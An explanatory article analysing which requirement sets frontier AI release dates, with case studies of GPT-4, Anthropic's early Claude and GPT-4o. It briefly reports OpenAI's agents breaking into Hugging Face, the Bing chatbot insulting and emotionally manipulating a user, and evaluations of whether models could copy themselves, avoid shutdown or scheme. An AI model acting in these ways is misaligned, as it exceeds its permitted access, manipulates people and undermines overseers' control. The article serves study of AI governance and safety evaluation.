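# What sets the release dates of frontier AI models: safety concerns or commercial readiness

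## How to tell which requirement set a release date

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude models and the OpenAI GPT models that run ChatGPT. Months can pass between the end of a model's main training run and its release to customers. In those months the developer improves the model, tests it, builds a product around it, finds chips to run it on and decides whether it can accept the remaining risks. The last of these jobs to finish is the binding constraint. It sets the release date, and finishing any of the others sooner would not change that date.

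Developers often give safety as the reason for a late release. Sometimes it clearly is, but a delay caused by a chip shortage or a disappointing model looks much the same from outside. The cause matters for safety work because fixing a safety problem can bring a release forward only if that problem was delaying it. If it was, the fix leaves less time to work on problems that company leaders understand less well, a worry Wei Dai raises in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*.

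### From pretraining to general availability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose team included over 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. After collecting and cleaning data, the developer begins pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant.

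Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. A newer variant rewards answers that pass a program's check, which suits mathematics and code. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification, so there may be no single day when the model is finished.

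Next the developer builds the system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters. One common filter is a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Meanwhile, testers check what the model can do and what a hostile user could get from it. Most large developers now have a safety framework, a written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. At launch they also publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

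A model's first users are often the developer's own staff. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released, because a system that speeds up a company's own research may be worth more inside the company than on sale. During a long wait before public release, the company may therefore already be using the model and gaining some of its value.

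Developers often open outside access in steps too, first to a few selected customers and then to any paying customer (general availability). "The release date" can mean the date of either step, and the two dates can have different causes.

Safety checks can fall at any of these points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal and external stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a company stops training for a safety reason, the model reaches its target performance later, and by launch the delay looks like slow progress on capability.

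### What can come last

Five requirements can each hold up a release:

- Capability. The model has to do well enough to justify a launch, usually better than the developer's previous model and not embarrassingly worse than a competitor's.
- Chips for serving. Running a model for millions of users takes computing power, just as training it does. Models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer need more of it for every request.
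- Product work. This covers the interface, the tools, the price, the reliability under load and the contracts with business customers.
- Safety. The developer has to finish its tests, and then build whatever safeguards the results call for.
- Government permission. So far this has rarely been a formal step.

CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* pointed out in late 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety. There are legal duties elsewhere, and OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those rules centre on assessing and reporting risk. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stronger rules. According to WPXI's *Anthropic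 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a block on deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Under such a law, the date of government permission would be another date to compare when working out which requirement set a release date.

A rival's launch doesn't belong on the list, because a developer can release its own model without waiting for one. The launch does increase what the developer loses with each further day of waiting, and the developer can respond by adding staff, cutting features or accepting more risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a pressure that works through other things, such as evaluation, safety margins and deployment timing, and adds that analysts need to establish those effects in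 each setting.

The general evidence that competition lowers safety standards is suggestive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and their own position, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a risk on the ground that racing makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. Neither study can show that a particular company lowered a particular standard, because the players had no safety team, lawyers or brand to protect, and the survey collected opinions. That evidence has to come from the record of each release.

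### The latest date wins

If each requirement has a date on which the developer meets it, the release date is the latest of them:

$$T_{\text{release}} = \max\left(T_{\text{capability}},\ T_{\text{product}},\ T_{\text{safety}},\ T_{\text{chips}},\ T_{\text{permission}}\right)$$

The table describes a hypothetical model that needs no government permission. The last column shows slack, the time between the day the developer meets a requirement and the day it releases the model.

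| Requirement | Ready on | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 March | 61 days |
| Product | 10 April | 21 days |
| Safety | 20 April | 11 days |
| Chips | 1 May | 0 days |

The model comes out on 1 May, when the chips arrive, 11 days after the safety team finishes on 20 April. If the safety team finished 15 days sooner, on 5 April, the release date would stay the same and the slack on safety would grow from 11 days to 26. The team could also spend ten more days on tests without delaying the release. If the chips arrived 15 days sooner, the release would move up by only 11 days, because it would then have to wait for the safety team to finish on 20 April.

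If the other dates stay the same but the safety work finishes on 1 June, the release moves to 1 June and safety is the binding constraint. If a better method then shortens the safety work by 45 days, that work finishes on 17 April, but the release moves up by only 31 days, to 1 May, because the chips aren't ready until then. The other 14 days become slack.

In general, if safety comes last and new work saves *s* days, the release moves forward by

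$$\min\left(s,\ T_{\text{safety}} - T_{\text{next}}\right)$$

where $T_{\text{next}}$ is the latest of the other dates. If safety doesn't come last, the gain is zero. So it isn't enough to know that safety was late. To estimate how far a safety fix could have moved a launch, one also needs the date of the runner-up, and companies hardly ever publish that.

### Where the formula fails

The formula wrongly treats the dates as independent. A more capable model may need stronger safeguards, which can push the safety date back, and nobody knows how much safety work there is to do until the test results are in. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that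 GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship, had reached Critical in cybersecurity and that stronger safeguards would follow.

Safeguards also use chips. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI stepped up its monitoring afterwards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If the invented model above had the same overhead, the chips available on 1 May would no longer be enough, and the release would be delayed. An observer would record a chip shortage, even though a safety decision had caused it.

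A second difficulty is that much of the work serves both safety and the product. Human feedback teaches a model to be helpful and also to refuse dangerous requests. A filter that blocks harmful answers is part of the product, and blocking too many harmless ones makes the product bad. If a company spends a month on such a filter, classifying that month as safety work or product work is partly arbitrary.

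The most serious problem is that the developer can change its own safety standard. $T_{\text{safety}}$ is the day the model meets a standard the company set, so the company can bring that date forward by lowering the standard, without fixing any safety problem. The invented model had a safety date of 1 June. If management decides in April that the tests already passed are sufficient, the model is released on 1 May, and an outsider might credit the safety team with saving a month.

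OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. Outsiders could see the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions, and its leadership makes the final decision on deployment after hearing its internal safety advisers.

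Standards can also rise. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold, so the standard was changing as the model approached it. Interpreting a case correctly therefore requires knowing which version of the rules applied and whether it changed during the wait.

### Three kinds of safety gate

What a safety fix can achieve also depends on how the company has arranged its decision.

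In a condition-based hold, the release waits until the model meets a stated safety standard, so a fix can change the date to the extent that the standard allows. Anthropic described such a hold in November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. How firmly a hold binds the company depends on its condition. An outsider could in principle check "until the classifier blocks a stated share of attacks", but "until we are satisfied" lets the company end the wait whenever it likes.

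In deadline-based testing, the company picks the launch date first and the testers work in whatever time is left. Better tools let them find or repair more problems in that time, which changes the residual risk (the risk that remains at launch) but not the launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Shorter reviews are consistent with deadline-based testing, but also with a company having automated its tests, and OpenAI says it has built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent releases. The two cases differ in whether a bad result could still have stopped the launch.

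A restricted release goes ahead on schedule with some users excluded or some capabilities blocked. A safety fix can then let in more customers or stop the model from refusing a class of legitimate requests, but it doesn't move the first release date. It may move the date of general availability. The formula applies separately to that date, and one of its terms is the number of chips needed to serve a much larger public.

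A company might hold a model until a safeguard works, then give testers a fixed two weeks, and then launch the same model with its riskiest functions switched off.

### Four questions for each case

The best sign that everything else was ready is that people were already using the model for real work. If selected customers had it and liked it, then capability and most of the product work were done. A chip shortage is harder to rule out, because a company can have enough chips to serve fifty customers but not fifty million. Access limited for safety reasons can look the same as access limited by a chip shortage for months.

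The event that ended the wait can indicate which requirement set the release date. If general release followed soon after a new classifier passed its tests, safety was probably the constraint. If it followed the opening of a data centre, or came the day after a rival's launch with the safeguards unchanged, the safety explanation is much weaker. A cancelled model has no such event, so explanations of why it was held back rely more on testimony.

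Claims about what set a release date often rely on five kinds of source, and the most trustworthy tend to be the narrowest in scope.

Securities filings are the best evidence that a delay happened, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, disclosed in October 2026 that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, cites that legal risk in concluding that something really was delayed, but notes that no outsider saw the original date. Filings are less useful for explaining a delay, because the lawyers who write them list every conceivable risk and seldom rank the causes.

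Outside evaluators come next. They have their own reputations to lose, and some now have extensive access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors OpenAI engaged in November 2026 can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible. The terms still limit what they can publish. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, one of the four, to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Because the assessors' task is alignment and safeguards, they may be able to tell whether safety was ready in May, but they will probably have nothing to report about the chips.

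Insiders' accounts are the most informative, because no one else could have seen all the dates side by side, but they rank third in reliability. A safety researcher knows when her own tests ended but may have heard only rumours about the data centre. Accounts from people who left in anger or speak anonymously need support from documents or from colleagues who had different interests. Allegations in a lawsuit call for the same caution. In its suit against OpenAI, which ITPro also describes, California accuses the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, but this is one party's claim until a court has tested the evidence.

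System cards are useful for learning what the developer tested, what it found and which safeguards it added, but much less useful for explaining the timing of a release. Their main weakness is that the developer decides what goes in them. Amodei has conceded this about Anthropic's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Coverage of internal use is especially thin. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what developers should disclose about it, so a card may not show how long staff had been working with a model before anyone else could.

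Company statements are the weakest evidence about motives, but they are good evidence about facts that anyone can check, such as the day a model went on sale. An admission that hurts the company should count for more than a statement that flatters it. For example, a chief executive is more believable saying "we ran out of chips" than "we cared too much about safety".

The third question is what the company gained by giving its reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The essay, which also announced the training delay, appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. According to WPXI, the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it was published. Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the stock at that day's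 close, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements slow its releases in the same month as California's suit, when it had a strong reason to look careful. These circumstances don't make the claims false, because a company that did wait for safety would also want to say so. A stated reason therefore needs support from the answers to the first two questions before it can settle a case.

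## GPT-4, 2022 to 2023: the months between training and launch

OpenAI was the first developer to publicly hold back a language model and give safety as the reason. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It called the plan a staged release, and published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It released the full model without having fixed anything, after watching for misuse of the smaller versions and finding no strong evidence of any. Other researchers had also built comparable models by then. GPT-2 wasn't for sale, so the nine-month delay cost OpenAI little or no revenue.

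By 2022 OpenAI had products to sell, and a large partner, Microsoft, wanted to put its models into a search engine. These commercial interests make it harder to tell what set GPT-4's release date. GPT-4 is also an old case, since its successors are far more capable and OpenAI hadn't yet adopted a written safety framework when it launched the model on 14 March 2023. But the company published the month training ended, the launch date and a figure for the time it spent on safety, so outsiders can at least check the three against each other.

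### The calendar

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company started recruiting outside testers the same month.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Training ends and outside testing begins |
| 23 November 2022 | A post on Microsoft's support site complains of a rude chatbot called "Sidney" |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-3.5 |
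| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a new Bing, running on GPT-4, to a limited set of users |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs internal adversarial tests on the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 between 195 and 225 days after training ended, depending on the day in August 2022 when it finished. OpenAI attributed six months of that wait to safety, but described the work in different ways. The system card says the time went to "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". The launch post says OpenAI spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, and lists better refusals among the results, along with better factual accuracy and steerability, which customers pay for. A footnote in the system card adds that some safety work started earlier, on unfinished versions of the model. The six months therefore weren't a separate period that began when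 the product was ready, and subtracting them from the release date wouldn't show when GPT-4 would otherwise have come out.

OpenAI says it waited six months to launch GPT-4 partly because it worried that launching such a model would set off a race in which safety standards fell. This risk had little to do with GPT-4's own behaviour. Delay was itself the safety measure against it, so better refusal training wouldn't have shortened the wait needed for that purpose. OpenAI also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how the timing and style of the launch would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI launched in March anyway, so it can't have been waiting until it no longer had this concern.

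### What OpenAI did with the time

More than 50 experts, in fields including nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare, red-teamed GPT-4, meaning they tested it as an attacker would by trying to get harmful answers out of it. They first tested an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and later versions closer to the one OpenAI released. The weapons specialists found that the model could shorten the search for public but hard-to-find information, which would most help people without scientific training. They also found many of its answers too vague or inaccurate to use. The cybersecurity testers reported that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but did poorly at building attacks on them. OpenAI used some of these findings in training. For example, it collected extra data to teach the model to refuse questions about making dangerous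 chemicals.

OpenAI changed the model's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Trainers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward. The company could teach GPT-4 to refuse certain requests by telling the trainers to favour refusals.

That method made the early version refuse some harmless requests and hedge too much, so OpenAI added a second reward. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, an answer with forbidden content or a safe answer. The model earned the reward for refusing harmful prompts and for answering prompts known to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical harmless ones, and used the rubric to check that GPT-4 answered those.

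To reduce false answers, OpenAI trained on examples that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November, so OpenAI couldn't have done this in the first three months after training. Some of the improvement it counted as safety work therefore depended on first having a popular product.

OpenAI published these results for the launch version:

| Measure | Result | Compared with |
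|---|---|---|
| Answering requests for forbidden content | 82% less often | GPT-3.5 |
| Following policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | 0.73%, down from 6.48% | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented claims in open-ended answers | 19 percentage points better | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented claims about a supplied text | 29 percentage points better | GPT-3.5 |
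| TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods | About 60%, up from about 30% | An earlier version |
| Human raters preferring its answer | 70.2% of prompts | GPT-3.5 |

Only the TruthfulQA row compares GPT-4 with an earlier version of itself. The other rows compare it with GPT-3.5, a weaker model from an earlier training run, so they mix the effect of the safety work with the effect of a better base model. The TruthfulQA gain is easier to attribute to feedback training, because the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the large gap appeared after that training. Refusals matter most to the claim that the months before launch made the model safer, but OpenAI gave no figures comparing the same model's refusals in August and March.

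In the most unusual outside test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at all three. But ARC had only early versions, which it couldn't train further for the task. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own training on it, before anyone could judge these abilities reliably. OpenAI released GPT-4 without those tests, so finishing the evaluation wasn't a condition of release. It may have thought that the early versions had failed by a wide enough margin.

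### Which requirement came last

GPT-4's raw capability was in place long before its launch in March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored in around the bottom 10%. It also reports that feedback training made no significant difference to exam performance, so the ability came from the training run that ended in August. OpenAI staff were using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming before the launch.

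The August model was still a poor product. OpenAI wrote that the base model needed careful prompting even to recognise that it should answer a question, and its expert testers found that version hard to work with. A company with no interest in safety would still have had to do much of the feedback training, which is why some researchers argue that such training speeds up deployment.

GPT-4 might not have needed seven months of work before it could be sold. The early version that testers used could already follow instructions, and OpenAI could perhaps have sold something like it in 2022. If so, most of the remaining work was on refusals, accuracy and overcaution, and OpenAI's account of the wait is closer to the truth. The company hasn't published when that early version was ready, which matters more to this question than any other date.

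OpenAI was also short of chips. On launch day it capped paying subscribers' use of GPT-4, put developers on a waiting list and warned that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". The shortage limited how many people could use the model in March, but it didn't prevent the launch. A January launch might have required tighter limits. OpenAI handled image input similarly, releasing the text version while it limited the image feature to a single partner and prepared for wider availability.

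The last safety test on record took place on 10 March, four days before the launch. The short gap fits two explanations equally well: OpenAI tested until a fixed release date, or it held the release until the model met a safety condition. OpenAI published no threshold that the model had to pass that day, and no result from that day that changed the plan.

Post-training was probably the last step before launch. It made GPT-4 both safer and more saleable, so the record doesn't show that safety alone set the date. It also doesn't show that OpenAI was merely describing ordinary product work as safety. A customer who wanted help with a spreadsheet would hardly have noticed the rubric for refusals or the expert testing on weapons, yet both took real effort.

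### Bing went first

Microsoft had already released a version of GPT-4 to customers in the new Bing, which opened on 7 February 2023, 35 days before OpenAI's launch. It did not confirm that the model was GPT-4 until the day of that launch. The chatbot soon produced insults and falsehoods. Fortune (2023) reported that in a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and argued that he was unhappy in his marriage. Microsoft and OpenAI replied that such feedback was one reason for sharing the technology with the public. On that view, some safety work can only begin after release, so a developer cannot finish all of it beforehand.

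Business Today (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway and then spent months getting the chatbot to handle long conversations. The story makes OpenAI look good, and it came out four months after the chatbot had embarrassed Microsoft. Still, it fits the dates, because OpenAI kept working on its own version for five weeks after Microsoft released the chatbot.

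Those 35 days are a rough estimate of how long OpenAI's higher standard delayed the launch. OpenAI could probably have launched in early February if it had been willing to release what Microsoft did, with the same narrow access. Whether to call the difference safety is again partly a matter of judgment, since a search engine that insults people is also a worse product. Press accounts conflict on whether Microsoft's version had any feedback training, so it isn't clear how much of Bing's behaviour more of that training would have prevented.

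Microsoft may have had a usable chatbot much earlier. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* describes tests in India and Indonesia between November 2022 and January 2023, and the support post about "Sidney" dates from that period. Semafor noted that Microsoft didn't at first disclose the tests in India.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board for such decisions. Microsoft says they established its review process in 2021 and used it on GPT-4. Several accounts say the India test went ahead before the board had approved it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't tell the company's directors about the test. Windows Central relays a report that one independent director heard about it from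 an employee after a board meeting. Hagey also writes that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

These accounts draw on insiders, and the directors had fallen out with Altman and dismissed him for a few days in November 2023. Sworn testimony now supports the accounts on the main point. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. She conceded that the model itself posed no huge risk, but objected to the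 precedent. Courthouse News describes the software in the same testimony as test versions of ChatGPT, so there is some doubt about exactly what the Indian users had.

If the accounts are right, Microsoft ran the test without waiting for the board's approval, so the approval process didn't delay it. The accounts don't cover OpenAI's own launch in March, by which time the board may well have finished its review. They do show that in 2022 a partner could give the public access to a model before it had formal safety approval, and that the directors who were supposed to oversee the approval process could be among the last to know.

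### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up the industry's progress by showing what such a model could do. In March 2023 Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. It released Claude commercially on 14 March, the same day as GPT-4.

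By Anthropic's account, the wait ended because other companies had publicly caught up, most visibly OpenAI with ChatGPT. The timing therefore depended on events outside Anthropic's control. If that account is complete, Anthropic wouldn't have released Claude any earlier even if, in September 2022, it had found a better way to stop the model from giving dangerous answers. But the account may be incomplete. Anthropic was a young company with no consumer business, and it hasn't published when it had a product and enough chips to serve it.

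In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper compares the two companies and examines how outsiders can tell whether a promise about AI is sincere. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points to costly signals, which are pledges or actions that make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it fails to follow through. Without such a penalty, a promise is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company can make it too.

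The full study distinguishes four ways a government or company can make a signal costly. It can limit its own options with a public commitment, spend money at the start that it can't recover, accept costs that come later, or pay up front for something whose cost it can partly recover. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner put Anthropic's delay among the costs that come later, because the company gave up revenue it might have earned by being first. They thought this made its commitment to safety more credible.

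Toner and her two co-authors treated the GPT-4 system card as a signal in OpenAI's favor because the company had described its own model's faults at length. But they judged that OpenAI's other conduct had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had alarmed competitors, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. The researchers thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the study came out, which gave her unusual knowledge of the company and a stake in the argument.

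OpenAI seems to have lost little by holding GPT-4 for seven months, and far less than Anthropic lost by holding Claude for most of a year. OpenAI had ChatGPT on the market for the last three and a half of those seven months, and its staff were already using GPT-4. The model was still well ahead when it came out, scoring 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, against 70.7% for the best outside language model under similar test conditions. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first widely used chatbot, along with the kind of user feedback that OpenAI then used to improve GPT-4. Nobody can reliably estimate that loss, because nobody outside Anthropic can say how the Claude of 2022 would have done with the public.

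A large sacrifice is good evidence that a company was sincere about its motives, but weaker evidence that the sacrifice worked. Anthropic did not publicly explain its restraint until March 2023, so OpenAI and Google had no public signal to respond to during the months when its example might still have slowed them down.

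## GPT-4o, 2024: testing fitted to a launch date

The last safety test on record for GPT-4 took place four days before its launch, so OpenAI may have been testing until a fixed date or waiting for the model to pass. GPT-4o came out fourteen months later, on 13 May 2024. Insiders say that leaders chose that date and the safety staff did what testing they could before it.

GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single neural network. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the model matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code at half the price for developers, and it could answer speech in about a third of a second. Since releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had also adopted its first safety framework, which rated a model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. On paper, a bad result could stop the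 launch, because OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

### A date set by Google's conference

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, relied on anonymous accounts from current and former employees and others who knew the company. These sources said OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features and preview a model similar to GPT-4o at a developer conference on 14 May, and that OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before to draw attention away from Google.

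One source said the safety teams got nine days and worked 20 hours a day or more. They asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date couldn't move. On launch day the safety teams hadn't finished or verified all the tests, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe.

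The Washington Post had published a similar account in July 2024, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Three people told the Post that the safety team felt pressure to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in one week, to meet the launch date that leadership had chosen. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one employee complained that the company had planned it before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, said the team had completed all of them on a compressed schedule and was rethinking its approach.

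The party is weak evidence, since a company can cancel one. Murati's answer to the safety teams is much stronger evidence, if the source reported it correctly, because she had the authority to delay a launch and had used it before. OpenAI denies the account and says only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. But the preparedness team's representative conceded that the schedule was tight, which is hard to reconcile with a release date that depended on the tests.

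Families suing OpenAI over deaths they link to GPT-4o make a stronger claim. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. It repeats the employee's remark about the party, so at least part of it rests on the earlier reporting, and the complaint shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

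### What gives way when the date can't move

Safety testers normally prepare the tests, wait for the training team to finish the model, run the tests, report problems and test again after the fixes. Then a review group considers the results and the company writes them up. Training often overruns, and if the launch date doesn't move, less time is left for the steps after training.

The easiest way to save time is to test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved while training continues. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o, and the first started in early March, about ten weeks before launch, on versions still in development. This outside work, much of it aimed at the voice features, explains how OpenAI could describe its testing as extensive while its staff complained of having a week for the formal tests for catastrophic risk. Results from a checkpoint are useful only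 to the extent that the final model behaves the same way.

Expensive tests are the next to be cut. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a lot of information about them, so testers train a special version that answers everything and measure what it can do. This takes custom data, outside specialists and time. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave experts and novices a research-only version without refusals and scored their answers to questions about creating a biological threat. It seems to have done less for later models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had run tests of this kind only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a model from early 2025, gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for the newer models. CyberScoop quotes Steven Adler,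 a former OpenAI safety researcher, who accepted that people can disagree about whether such tests are necessary but wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment.

Other tests may not happen until after the launch. METR, which grew out of the ARC team that had tested GPT-4 before its release, assessed GPT-4o only after the text version was public. So did Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. If Apollo had thought it likely, OpenAI would have had to withdraw a model that people were already using. Red-teaming continued until late June, and OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

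Checking surprising results also takes time. In the persuasion tests, articles and chatbots by GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than text by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put the model's rating just over the line from low to medium. Kahn and colleagues report that after the launch, a safety researcher found that the true rating might be high, which would have barred release. OpenAI says the higher scores came from a flaw in the method. That may be right, but if the scores had appeared before the launch, somebody would have had to find the flaw before the model could be released, and the schedule left no time for that.

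A longer test period wouldn't have caught everything. The lawsuits are about people who became emotionally dependent on GPT-4o, and none of the framework's four areas covered dependence. OpenAI's testers noticed users speaking to the model as if they had bonded with it, but the system card calls these cases apparently benign and leaves them for further study.

### The voice mode waited

The most impressive part of the May event was a live spoken conversation with GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't release that feature the same day. Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that users could send the new model text and images, and it replied in text. The app's existing voice button still worked, but it ran a chain of older systems, with one model turning speech into text and another reading the answer aloud. OpenAI said in its launch post that it needed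 weeks or months more to work on infrastructure, usability and safety before it could release the rest.

OpenAI planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of paying subscribers in late June. On 25 June, 9to5Google (2024) reported that this release had been delayed by at least a month. OpenAI attributed the delay to work on the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, on the user experience, and on the infrastructure needed to serve millions of people without slowing the replies. It expected to reach all Plus subscribers in the autumn, and VentureBeat quotes it as saying that the exact timing depended on meeting a "high safety and reliability bar".

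OpenAI did real safety work on GPT-4o's voice. In rare cases during testing, the model had started talking in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI trained it to use a few preset voices and added a classifier that checks the output as the model speaks and cuts it off if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices. It correctly refused 98% of such requests at release, up from 83% in an early version. OpenAI doesn't date the early version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra month.

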